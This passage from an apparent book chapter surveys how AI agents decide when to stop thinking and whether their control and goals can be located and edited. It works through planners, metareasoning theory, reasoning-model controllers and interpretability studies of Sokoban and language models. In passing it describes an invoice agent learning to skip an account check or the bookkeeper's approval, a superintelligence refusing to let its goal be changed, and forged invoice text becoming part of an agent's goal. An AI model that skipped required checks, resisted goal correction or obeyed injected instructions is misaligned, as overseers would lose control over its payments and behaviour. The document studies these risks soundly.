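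Of these designs, TLPlan and TALplanner are the easiest to correct, since each formula can be understood on its own and a mistake in one has limited consequences. PRS is nearly as easy to correct when its plans follow procedures that people already know. MRS makes individual preferences easy to edit, but their combined effect can be hard to foresee. BB1 gives the best account of why it took a particular step, but it keeps rewriting its strategy, so it may replace a person's edits to the current priorities a few cycles later.

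Learning weakens these advantages even when its results are explicit. Carbonell and colleagues deliberately kept PRODIGY's learned rules open to inspection so that one learning module could use what another had learned, but a rule that other modules can read isn't necessarily clear to a person. Zito-Wolf describes the rules as typically verbose before PRODIGY compressed them, and Etzioni and Minton acknowledge in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* that the rules often retained irrelevant features of the training examples. Such features could mislead a reader, like the always-true conditions in XCON.

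Correcting the knowledge behind a learned rule may not correct the rule. If the invoice agent's estimate of the loss from a wrong account is mistaken, changing the estimate in Soar won't change the chunk built from it. The old preference will still prevent the tie that would have led Soar to use the new estimate. In 1988, Laird published a solution in which Soar learns further rules that override the faulty ones, which changes the behaviour but makes the memory harder to follow. PRODIGY can at least delete a rule. STATIC offers the cleanest remedy, because its rules come entirely from the descriptions of actions, so people can correct a description and generate the rules again. Like the automatic compiler in HERACLES, it generates the fast version from a readable source that it keeps.

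PRODIGY's QUALITY module let people correct control knowledge without reading it. It showed an expert a finished plan and asked for a better one. After checking that the expert's plan worked and scored higher on a given quality measure, it compared the decisions behind the two plans and built rules that would lead to the better one. Veloso and colleagues designed it so that the expert didn't need to understand PRODIGY's search. However, the expert approved only the plan, and the rules QUALITY drew from it would also affect plans the expert had never seen.

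All of these learning systems fail the test of protection in one respect, because experience of the task changes the meta level by design. How much this matters depends on what the learned rules can affect. Suppose the invoice agent learns to save time, and its comparisons of account numbers have found nothing wrong in 2,000 invoices. A rule that skips the comparison will score very well on the utility measure above until the first forgery. PRODIGY's design avoids this danger if the comparison is a precondition of the payment action, since control rules can change how the planner searches but can't remove a precondition. If the comparison is an optional step, the agent can learn to skip it.

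## Weighing whether more thinking is worth its cost

PRODIGY kept a learned rule only if the rule saved more time than it took to test. An agent can make the same comparison for each step of its own thinking, and act once no further step is worth the time. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applied this idea to a game-playing program, and their later book *Do the Right Thing* developed it into a general theory of what a meta level should compute. If control required a separate meta level, we would expect to find the reason in this theory.

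### The value of a computation

Suppose the agent always has a preferred action, the one it would take if it had to act at once. More thinking helps only if it might lead to a better action. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises the chapter of the book that defines the value of a computation:

value = expected utility of the action preferred afterwards − expected utility of the action preferred now − cost of the time taken.

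Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Ideally, the agent carries out the computation with the highest value, repeats this until every remaining computation has a negative value, and then takes its preferred action. A computation that can't change the action is never worth the time. For example, once the invoice agent has found a wrong account number and will withhold payment regardless, it gains nothing by checking the arithmetic.

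As an example, take an answer that has a 0.7 chance of being right and is worth 100 if right and nothing if wrong, so its expected utility is 70. A check costs 5, finds and repairs 80 per cent of errors, and raises no false alarms. It would repair 80 per cent of the 30 per cent of answers that are wrong, which raises the chance of a right answer to 0.94. That is a gain of 24 and a net value of 19, so the agent should run the check. The same check is worth less when the answer is more likely to be right:

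| Chance that the answer is right | Gain from the check | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 24 | 19 |
| 0.94 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.98 | 1.6 | −3.4 |

The agent should therefore stop after one check, even if it has a second, equally good check that works differently. Repeating the first check would probably miss the same errors and gain even less. The break-even probability is 0.9375.

False alarms can make thinking harmful even when it uses no resources. If the check also made 5 per cent of right answers wrong, it would lose 4.9 when the answer had a 0.98 probability of being right, more than the 1.6 it gained. Language models have a similar problem when they reason for too long and abandon a right answer.

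The calculation also depends on the agent's estimate of its own reliability. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 0.98 when the true figure is 0.7 will stop thinking immediately and miss the 19 it could have gained. Liu and colleagues distinguish sensitivity, how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, from calibration, how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. A stopping rule with a numerical threshold needs calibration. The evidence on whether language models have either is mixed, and some studies that Liu and colleagues survey conclude that models are still far from judging confidence effectively.

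The formula is useful to people who oversee an agent because it includes an explicit price for a mistake. Suppose the invoice agent spends 10p of computing time on comparing account numbers, and a payment to the wrong account would lose £1,240. The comparison is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 12,400 chance of preventing that loss. A bookkeeper who thinks the agent is careless can raise the price of a mistake in the formula.

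### Looking one step ahead

An agent can rarely calculate the value of a computation exactly, because that value depends on what it would compute next. Liu describes two simplifications. A meta-greedy agent compares single computations instead of sequences of them. Under the single-step assumption, it also values each computation as if it would act immediately afterwards. The theory further assumes that a given delay lowers the value of every action by the same amount. This would be false for the invoice agent if Harrow Paper offered a discount for early payment, because delay would make paying less attractive without changing the value of withholding payment.

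The single-step assumption fails when a step is useful only in combination with another. An example in Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, shows how. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth nothing. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it will act only if it is certain. It can investigate three questions:

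- **Is it indoors?** "Yes" proves that the gap is a staircase, and "no" rules nothing out.
- **Can it hear a dropped object land?** "Yes" rules out a canyon, and "no" rules out a staircase.
- **Can it walk around the gap?** "Yes" rules out a canyon, and "no" rules nothing out.

If the robot has time for only one question, it should ask whether it is indoors, because neither of the other two can settle on its own whether the gap is a hole. With time for two, it should start by dropping an object. If it hears the object land, it should then ask whether it is indoors. If it doesn't, it should ask whether it can walk around the gap. This plan has an expected utility of 5/12, compared with at most 1/3 for any plan that starts with a different question. A robot that looked only one step ahead would see no value in dropping an object and would start with the wrong question. If it could not tell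 whether it was indoors, it would ask nothing and walk away, even though the other two questions together can prove that the gap is a hole.

Russell and Wefald acknowledge in their 1989 paper that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Their program for the board game Othello still examined significantly fewer positions than alpha-beta search and soundly beat it. Alpha-beta is a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs scored positions the same way, so the advantage must have come from choosing better what to search.

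### The regress

Estimating the value of a check also takes computation time. The agent could first estimate whether that estimate is worth making, but then the same question arises again. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes this as a regress of higher-order decision problems, which appears as soon as a theory of rational choice allows for the chooser's limits. Philosophers have responded by trying to weaken the standards of rationality, or to judge behaviour by the quality of the deliberation that produced it.

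Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing what to compute can be very hard, so we can't dismiss the regress by assuming that each level's problem is much easier than the one below. In one of their problems, a newspaper company has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. Even if it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city, finding the best way to divide the time is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The best plan for five hours may be no help in finding the best plan for six. For example, with five hours, the company can save 2.5 by spending three on the first city and two on the second, but with six hours, it can save 4 by spending them all on the third.

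This difficulty goes away if each extra hour of thinking brings less benefit than the one before. But many algorithms have a setup phase that brings no improvement, so designers can't assume diminishing returns from the start.

Choosing which of several options to evaluate before picking one is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even when each option allows only one test and has only three possible values. The robot's problem of choosing questions is PSPACE-hard in general, and researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

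Conitzer and Sandholm recommend looking for approximations and for special cases that are easy to solve, and do not intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. The results concern the problem of choosing computations, which an agent with a single level also faces, so they don't favour either side in the dispute over separation.

### Fixed policies and 3-Lisp

The simplest way to end the regress is to give the agent a rule that it applies without evaluating the rule itself. In the example above, "check the answer if its chance of being right is below 0.9375" is such a rule. The designer has already weighed when checking is worthwhile, so the agent only has to compare two numbers. NEOMYCIN's designers ended its regress in a similar way, by fixing the order of its metarules. In *Do the right thing*, a summary of another chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, Furcy (1999) notes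 that they emphasize compiling decisions for speed.

A fixed rule is easy to predict, but it's only as good as the designer's assumptions. The threshold of 0.9375 would be wrong if the check used more resources or found fewer errors. In *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents*, Svegliato and Zilberstein make a similar criticism of existing methods for deciding when to stop anytime algorithms, which improve their answer over time and can return the best one so far whenever they have to stop. They argue that these methods rely on extensive preparation and on assumptions that limit their practical use.

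Brian Cantwell Smith's 1982 programming language 3-Lisp is designed with an endless series of levels. One interpreter runs the user's program, a second runs the first, and so on. The user's program can call a special kind of procedure that runs one level up. This procedure receives the state of the level below as data, including the expression being evaluated, the values of the variables and the work still to be done. It can inspect or change any of these before the lower level resumes.

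An ordinary computer can run this infinite tower because all but finitely many of its levels do the same thing. The implementation runs the program directly, as if the standard levels were there, and creates a real level only when the program calls for one.

Smith's tower does not specify when an agent should think about its own thinking or when it should stop, so a programmer still has to supply a policy. 3-Lisp also fails the test of protection, by design, because the user's program can change how the interpreter runs it even though the levels are explicit.

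### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by changing what a theory of rationality should assess. They reject the demand that an agent find the best computations for each decision, because this problem is often harder than the decision itself. They consider all the programs that a given machine can run, and ask which would do best in the agent's environment:

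best program = the program *l* that maximises V(*l*, M, E),

where V is the expected utility of running *l* on machine M in the set of environments E. A program that meets this standard is bounded-optimal. If a program spends time thinking about its own thinking, V already includes the effects of the delay. No further level is necessary, because the search for the best program is a job for the designer or a learning process, and the agent simply runs the result.

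Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that sorts mail. It must read the address on each letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It has several procedures for reading addresses, such as neural networks of different sizes, and the slower ones are more accurate. To illustrate the mathematics, they use three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

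If the deadline is 6 seconds away, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the most accurate procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives an expected quality of 0.25, the highest any sequence can achieve.

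The best program in each case is a fixed list of one or two procedures. Neither program has a component that estimates the value of computations, but both make the best possible use of the available time. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that using limited time well requires a separate meta level. The counterexample is narrow because the machine can run only fixed lists and stops automatically at the deadline. On a more flexible machine, the best program might well include a meta level, and Russell and Subramanian suggest studying search programs that make a meta-level decision at every step.

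One of their results shows that the stopping rule can be separated from the work without needing a much faster machine. Suppose the designer doesn't know how urgent the agent's decisions will be. The agent can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the three-procedure example, this sequence on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as the program designed for the actual deadlines does on the original machine. If the penalty for delay is known but there is no signal to stop, the designer also has to specify the quality level at which the agent should stop. Only that level needs to change under different time pressures.

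Bounded optimality doesn't require the best program to be one that people can understand. Russell and Subramanian expect the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane" and expect learning to play a large part in finding them. An agent could therefore be bounded-optimal even if its overseers have no idea when it will stop thinking.

### Teaching language models when to stop

Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths applied the value of computation to language models in 2024 under the name "rational metareasoning". They trained models with a reward based on how much written reasoning improved the final answer, minus a penalty for its length. The models learned to reason less where reasoning didn't help. This training put the stopping policy in the same network that did the reasoning.

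*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy in a second network. A small language model, the controller, guides another model, the reasoner, which works on the problem and stays fixed during training. The reasoner pauses at the ends of paragraphs, and the controller reads the reasoning so far. It then either lets the reasoner continue or adds a short instruction to the reasoner's text to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude.

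The controller learns from repeated attempts at the same problem. Correct attempts earn a fixed reward plus a bonus for brevity. If three correct attempts took 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens (the units of text a language model generates), they would earn the full bonus, half of it and none of it, respectively. Wrong attempts all receive the same penalty, whatever their length. This stops the controller from saving tokens by ending the reasoning before the answer is right. But the controller also gains nothing by giving up early on a problem the reasoner can't solve, even though giving up at once would be the right choice by Russell and Wefald's definition.

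With the 7-billion-parameter reasoner used in training, average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent, while the reasoning became 47.3 per cent shorter. The controller also worked with reasoners that were not used in its training. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it shortened the reasoning by 45.6 per cent, and average accuracy barely changed, from 62.3 to 62.1 per cent. Some differences on single benchmarks are tiny. For example, the larger model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 60.0 to 56.7 per cent, which is one problem out of 30.

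These savings are measured in the reasoner's tokens and exclude the controller's computation. The controller has 4 billion parameters and has to read the growing text at each pause, which adds substantially to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter reasoner. The regress therefore matters in practice, because the meta level's full benefit is the saving minus the computation needed to run it.

Wen and colleagues also tried a general-purpose model with 552 billion parameters as the controller. Their own small controller achieved an average accuracy 7.6 percentage points higher, with slightly shorter reasoning. A model can apparently be much more capable overall and still be worse at determining when to stop, although the small model's training on this exact task may explain part of the difference.

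Another approach is to estimate the effort before starting. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that had to replace one icon on a web page with another already in the project. It reread the icon library and reanalysed the whole project before changing two lines. Their method, E3, has the agent estimate which files and steps a task needs, try the smallest plan that could work, and widen its search only if a check fails. On 121 simulated editing tasks, E3 and the strongest method they compared it with both succeeded every time, but E3's cost was 85 per cent lower.

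The simulator assumes that an agent with the right information can always make the edit, so the figure measures wasted reading and is weak evidence of skill. In a smaller test with a real language model, agents wasted less effort to begin with, but E3 was still the fastest method. E3 depends on a good check, because it stops once an edit passes, even if the edit is incomplete. Yin and Feng also cite a system called Ares, which chooses how much reasoning to allow at each step and reportedly uses up to 52.7 per cent fewer reasoning tokens with similar success.

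### A function without a separate component

De Sabbata's models and MetaCtrl both perform a meta-level function, and the results suggest that it is useful. The theory gives no reason to prefer either a separate controller or a stopping policy mixed in with everything else the agent learned. Two agents have the same value if they stop at the same points, take the same time and give the same answers.

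The reasons for separation are therefore practical. Wen and colleagues can use one controller with several reasoners and train it without affecting the reasoners' abilities. People can also log the controller's choices, since each is one of four named actions. If they don't like those choices, they can replace the controller.

They can't read the controller's policy, however, or easily adjust it. The weight given to brevity affects the controller only during training, so a company that wanted more careful checking would have to retrain it. A bookkeeper could change the £1,240 in the invoice agent's stopping rule in a few seconds, even if the rule were in the middle of the payment code. For this kind of correction, an explicit price for mistakes is more useful than a separate component.

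An agent should treat permissions differently from other checks. If the invoice agent weighed the bookkeeper's approval like any other check, it would skip the approval for a £6,000 payment whenever it expected to lose less by skipping it than by waiting.

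## Signs of separate control and separate goals inside trained networks

A stopping policy that shares a network with the reasoning, as in De Sabbata's models, might still occupy a distinct part of that network, where people could find and adjust it. Researchers have looked for two such divisions. The first would separate a model's reasoning skills from the mechanism that decides when to use them, which would be a learned version of the line between object level and meta level. The second would separate a system's goal from the parts that pursue it. If the goal were stored separately, people could correct a misbehaving agent by replacing only the goal.

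### Knowing how and knowing when

A base model has learned only to continue text. There are two main ways to train it further into a "thinking" model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. In imitation training, or distillation, the model learns to reproduce reasoning written by a stronger model.

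Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea that base models already have skills such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end, and that further training mainly teaches them when to use these skills. They tried to rebuild thinking models from their base models by borrowing only the timing:

1. They recorded the thinking model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text, and averaged them over each sentence of its reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. This is a small network that has to describe each set of activations using a few entries from a dictionary. The final dictionaries had only 5 to 15 entries, so each entry had to stand for a broad kind of reasoning step.
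2. For each entry, they searched for a vector that produces the same kind of step in the base model when they add it to the base model's activations.
3. They ran both models on the same text. Where the two agreed on the next token, the hybrid wrote that token. Where they disagreed, the autoencoder classified the thinking model's activations, and the matching vector nudged the base model, which then wrote the token itself.

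If the thinking model is about to check a sum, for example, the classifier picks "checking" and the base model does the checking.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much the hybrid narrowed the accuracy gap between the base model and the thinking model. Four of their nine thinking models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family and were trained purely by reinforcement learning. For these, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average across three sets of mathematics problems, with vectors active on roughly 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the hybrids closed about 11 per cent. The ninth model, QwQ-32B, was trained both ways, and its hybrid closed about 20 per cent.

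Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas imitation installs new ones. Their evidence is stronger for the claim about reinforcement learning. A hybrid that succeeds must be drawing on abilities in the base model, since 15 vectors can't hold the answers to hundreds of problems. But if a hybrid fails, the base model may still have the ability, because a single vector per behaviour may be too crude to bring it out. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites separate evidence for the same contrast. Imitation adds a group of new attention heads (the units that bring information from earlier text to the current token), while reinforcement learning activates far fewer. But the survey also cites work in which models trained by reinforcement learning found solutions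 that their base models lacked.

Venhoff and colleagues made a broader claim in the October 2025 version, which covered five pairs of models. Its best hybrid, built from Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, scored 84.4 per cent on the MATH500 benchmark, closing 91 per cent of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B (63.4 per cent) and QwQ-32B (86.4 per cent). They counted QwQ-32B as a product of reinforcement learning and suggested that distillation, too, might mainly teach timing. In the revised version, they class QwQ-32B as mixed, report a much lower figure for it, and limit the claim about timing to reinforcement learning. The figure may be lower because the earlier hybrid tried several strengths for each vector and kept the token that the thinking model rated most probable, so the thinking model could influence more than the timing.

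A control experiment in the October version is another reason for caution. The hybrid still reached 77.8 per cent when it chose behaviours at random, so choosing the right behaviour at the right moment contributed only 6.6 of the 21 points gained. Most of the rest came from a general vector that made the base model's answers fuller and more explanatory.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the effect of reinforcement learning without classifying any behaviours. A small base model scored 10.0 per cent on 120 competition problems, and its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning scored 19.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the answers but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4 per cent, about nine-tenths of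 the full gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced 35 per cent of the gain on its own.

These few tokens resemble control decisions because each can redirect a long passage that the base model then writes. But a token can carry content as well as timing, so the experiment can't show that the trained model learned only timing. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", but these did not reproduce the benefit of the borrowed tokens, so they didn't capture whatever the trained model has learned about when to reconsider.

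*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers first taught models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models with only one strategy got better at problems that suited it but not at the other type, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60 per cent for forward reasoning and 50 per cent for backward. Models with both strategies did better because reinforcement learning could select between them. Reinforcement learning also made the models better at carrying out a strategy, so it taught them something about how to use a strategy as well as when.

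### The backtracking vector

Thinking models often interrupt their reasoning with "Wait" and try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behavior in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and in a thinking model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into that base model.

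They gave the base model text in which a thinking model backtracks, and recorded its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence. They then subtracted the average activations over the whole text to get a vector. Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations made it backtrack much more often, but adding it to the base model's did not. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction), and it didn't make the base model backtrack either.

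So the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and further training connected it to a response. In Venhoff and colleagues' account of reinforcement learning, the base model has the skill but doesn't use it at the right time. Here, the base model has a possible cue for when to backtrack but doesn't act on it, which resembles Nelson and Narens's case of monitoring without control.

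The resemblance is loose, because nobody knows what the vector represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "Wait". Ward and colleagues investigated whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. The vector is also present in much of the text where no backtracking follows, and sometimes absent where backtracking occurs. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together. Adding the vector changes the model's behaviour, but monitoring it alone would not reliably predict when the model will change course.

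### Retargeting the search

A replaceable goal would be even more useful for control than a replaceable sense of timing. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, argued that people could align an AI by editing its goal directly, a strategy called "retargeting the search". The strategy assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something people would be happy for it to pursue, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the AI has a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as input and works out how to achieve it, much as a navigation program accepts any destination. People with good enough tools for reading networks would then find both and make the concept the target of the search.

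Suppose training had left the invoice agent with the goal of clearing its inbox as fast as possible. The company would find the agent's concept of what the bookkeeper wants and make that concept the target of the agent's search. The agent would then use everything it knows about suppliers and emails to pursue the new goal.

This would solve the problem of a trained system pursuing a different goal from the one its developers intended. People would still have to choose a good target and express it in the AI's own concepts. Wentworth also expects they would have to repeat the retargeting during training, and doubts the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

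Wentworth expects trained systems to contain such a search because hard tasks break down into subtasks, and a system that can point the same search at each subtask doesn't need a new method every time. People do this constantly, as when the same person finds housing for 13 guests at two days' notice and then arranges to ship books abroad by Christmas. Retargeting would replace only the outermost goal, and the search could still set its own subgoals.

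In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that training would produce such a clean separation. He argued that no network can compare 10^100 plans, so most of the work is generating a few good candidates. If a system has only ever had one goal, training will favour shortcuts that suit that goal, since they need less computation than general methods. Another comment gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. A programmer could easily make the search maximise the number of pawns instead, but the heuristics and endgame tables would no longer help.

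Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a useful guide to any destination. They disagree about whether a trained network's competence is more like this kind of general shortcut or more like an endgame table, which only helps with one goal. Shah agreed that a network could have the design Wentworth described, but still expected search to play a smaller part than specialised knowledge.

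Nate Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be, by default, a tangle with no clearly separate goal. Soares has argued that the main difficulty in alignment is pointing a powerful AI at any goal at all, but rejects some readers' conclusion that such an AI will have a clean "goal slot" that people can fill with the right goal. Soares thinks that building even an approximate goal slot, one that stays stable while the system reflects on itself, would take a mastery of cognition that people are unlikely to have. Soares does expect a full superintelligence to have organized itself around a particular goal, but by then it wouldn't let anyone change that goal.

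### Planning inside Sokoban networks

The clearest example of a learned search process is in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network, called a DRC, has three layers that each run three times for every move. It has no built-in planning program or model of the game, and it learned to play from rewards.

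Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes could predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the whole level. The plan improved when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait before its first move.

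They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and point towards the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage success rates on 200 levels of each type, with results for vectors from random probes for comparison.

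| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another network of this design and found its plan without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid laid over the board, and 59 of them store planned routes. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. Erasing the contents of these 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. By changing the box-movement channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the network take a different action of their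 choice 86.3 per cent of the time. The figure for the agent-movement channels was 53.2 per cent, because those channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box.

The weights between the channels show how the search works. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative value travels back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to extend the search. They made the weights that lengthen routes 1.4 times as large, which enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

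The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, though its search doesn't take the goal as a replaceable input. The channels that hold the plan also roughly estimate how good each move is. Training penalised every step, but the network doesn't store its preference for short routes as a value. The channel values don't reflect a route's length, and the network usually chooses short routes because they connect to a target first. Like MYCIN's diagnostic strategy, this preference is a side effect of the order in which the system does things.

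All of these interventions changed the plan but not the goal. In Bush and colleagues' experiment, the agent still put every box on a target, but by a worse route. Altering the channels that record where the targets are might make the network treat an empty square as a target, but that would give it a false representation of the board rather than a new goal. Every Sokoban level has the same goal, so an adjustable goal would not have helped the network during training.

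The network does show one kind of meta-level behaviour. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that it learned to pace in circles before pushing a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step, because this gives it more time to plan. Extra computation at the start of a level raises the share of levels it solves. The network therefore trades off thinking time against lost points, as Russell and Wefald's theory recommends, but it chooses to think by making an ordinary move on the board.

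### Looking for goals in Craftax

A search that can switch between aims should be easier to find in a game that has many of them. The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to retarget an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with about 5 million weights, and it was trained for a billion steps.

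The first attempt used linear probes, which predicted the agent's likely goals accurately. Probes that received only the agent's view of the game were also accurate, so the activations seemed to contain no information about goals beyond what was in that view. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The second attempt changed the weights. The experimenters trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one for killing cows only. They then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, were enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

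*Searching for Goals* interprets this as evidence of partly retargetable reflexes, such as going for a cow when conditions are right, but not of long-range reasoning that people could redirect to a new goal. The result supports Shah's expectation more than Wentworth's, because the agent seemed to have separate sets of weights for particular goals instead of one set that could work for any goal. The method also needs a retrained copy for every new goal, so it is a compact form of further training.

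One small agent can't settle the question. The failure of linear probes to find a goal is also weak evidence that the goal is absent, because these probes detect only information encoded in a simple form. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed non-linear probes to recover a rough map, including the goal's approximate position, from the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated small grids.

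That agent's behaviour did not fully fit the single goal of reaching the exit. It solved every level in which it needed a key to open a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

### A goal that the model rereads

If any trained network has a replaceable goal, a language model should, because people constantly give language models new tasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model as it wrote programs with two to four subtasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output identifies the next subtask before the model starts writing it. When they copied this output into the model partway through a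 program in another programming language, the model usually wrote different code for the same subtask.

In a further experiment, as the model was about to start its next subtask, they gave a larger set of 250 heads the task description from a different prompt. The rest of the network still received the original description. The model switched to the other prompt's subtask about 94 per cent of the time, even when the two programs were in different languages.

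Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model frequently rereads the task in the prompt, compares it with what it has written so far, and works out what is left to do. They argue that it doesn't carry its goal forward from token to token. A transformer uses up a layer each time it passes information to a later token, and in this model the goal becomes readable only after layer 40 of 64, so a goal carried this way could last only about 24 tokens. Yet they routinely saw goals persist for more than 30.

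The nearest thing to a goal slot in this model may therefore be the task description, which is outside the network and already editable by people. That makes it easy to correct the goal, but also hard to protect it. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test hostile text. But if the invoice agent's model also rebuilds its goal from the prompt as it works, a forged instruction in an invoice included in that prompt has many chances to become part of the goal.

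### Separations that people can rely on

The hybrids that Venhoff and colleagues built are reconstructions, like Clancey's account of MYCIN's strategy. The thinking model does not use their dictionary or vectors, so editing either would change only the hybrid. They also did not extract the timing as a separate part, since the hybrid gets it by running the whole thinking model alongside the base model. A company could use a hybrid as its agent and log or disable each of the 5 to 15 behaviours, but it would have to run two models, and for a model trained by reinforcement learning it would lose about a quarter of the benefit of the training.

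The Sokoban channels and the 250 heads are different, because researchers changed them and the system's behaviour changed accordingly, which shows that the system uses them. They still may not be reliable for control, because the system may have other ways of doing the same thing. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the original 122 heads from reading the task, the model carried out the next subtask almost as well as before, apparently because other heads passed on the same information. Performance fell sharply only when they did this to all 250. If someone removed a dangerous goal from the 122 heads, the model might well keep pursuing it.

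A 94 per cent success rate is impressive for an experiment on a network's internals but would be poor for a spending limit. If such an intervention were the only thing stopping the invoice agent from making unapproved payments above £5,000, and it failed 6 per cent of the time, about 60 of every 1,000 such payments the agent tried to make would go through.

Labels for a network's parts also apply only to that network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channel in four other Sokoban networks, which is good evidence that training tends to produce this structure. But they had to relabel the channels in each network, and a company that relied on such labels would have to check them whenever it retrained its agent.

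## Training models to follow instructions without a separate controller

The company could write "never pay more than £5,000 without approval" at the top of its agent's prompt and choose a model trained to obey such instructions. It would then rely on the behaviour of the whole network rather than on switches inside it. Most people who use language models already control them this way. This requires no understanding of the network's internals and no second program, and a well-trained model may apply an instruction sensibly to a case its author never considered. If training could make this reliable enough, control would not require separate object and meta levels.

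### One stream of tokens

A language model receives commands and data in the same form. The harness joins the company's policy, the bookkeeper's request and the text of an invoice into one sequence of tokens. It can put marker tokens between them, but the network has to learn what the markers mean.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first step of processing, where the network replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "pay" gets the same embedding whether the bookkeeper or a supplier wrote it, so the model has to infer from context whether to carry out a sentence or treat it as material to work on.

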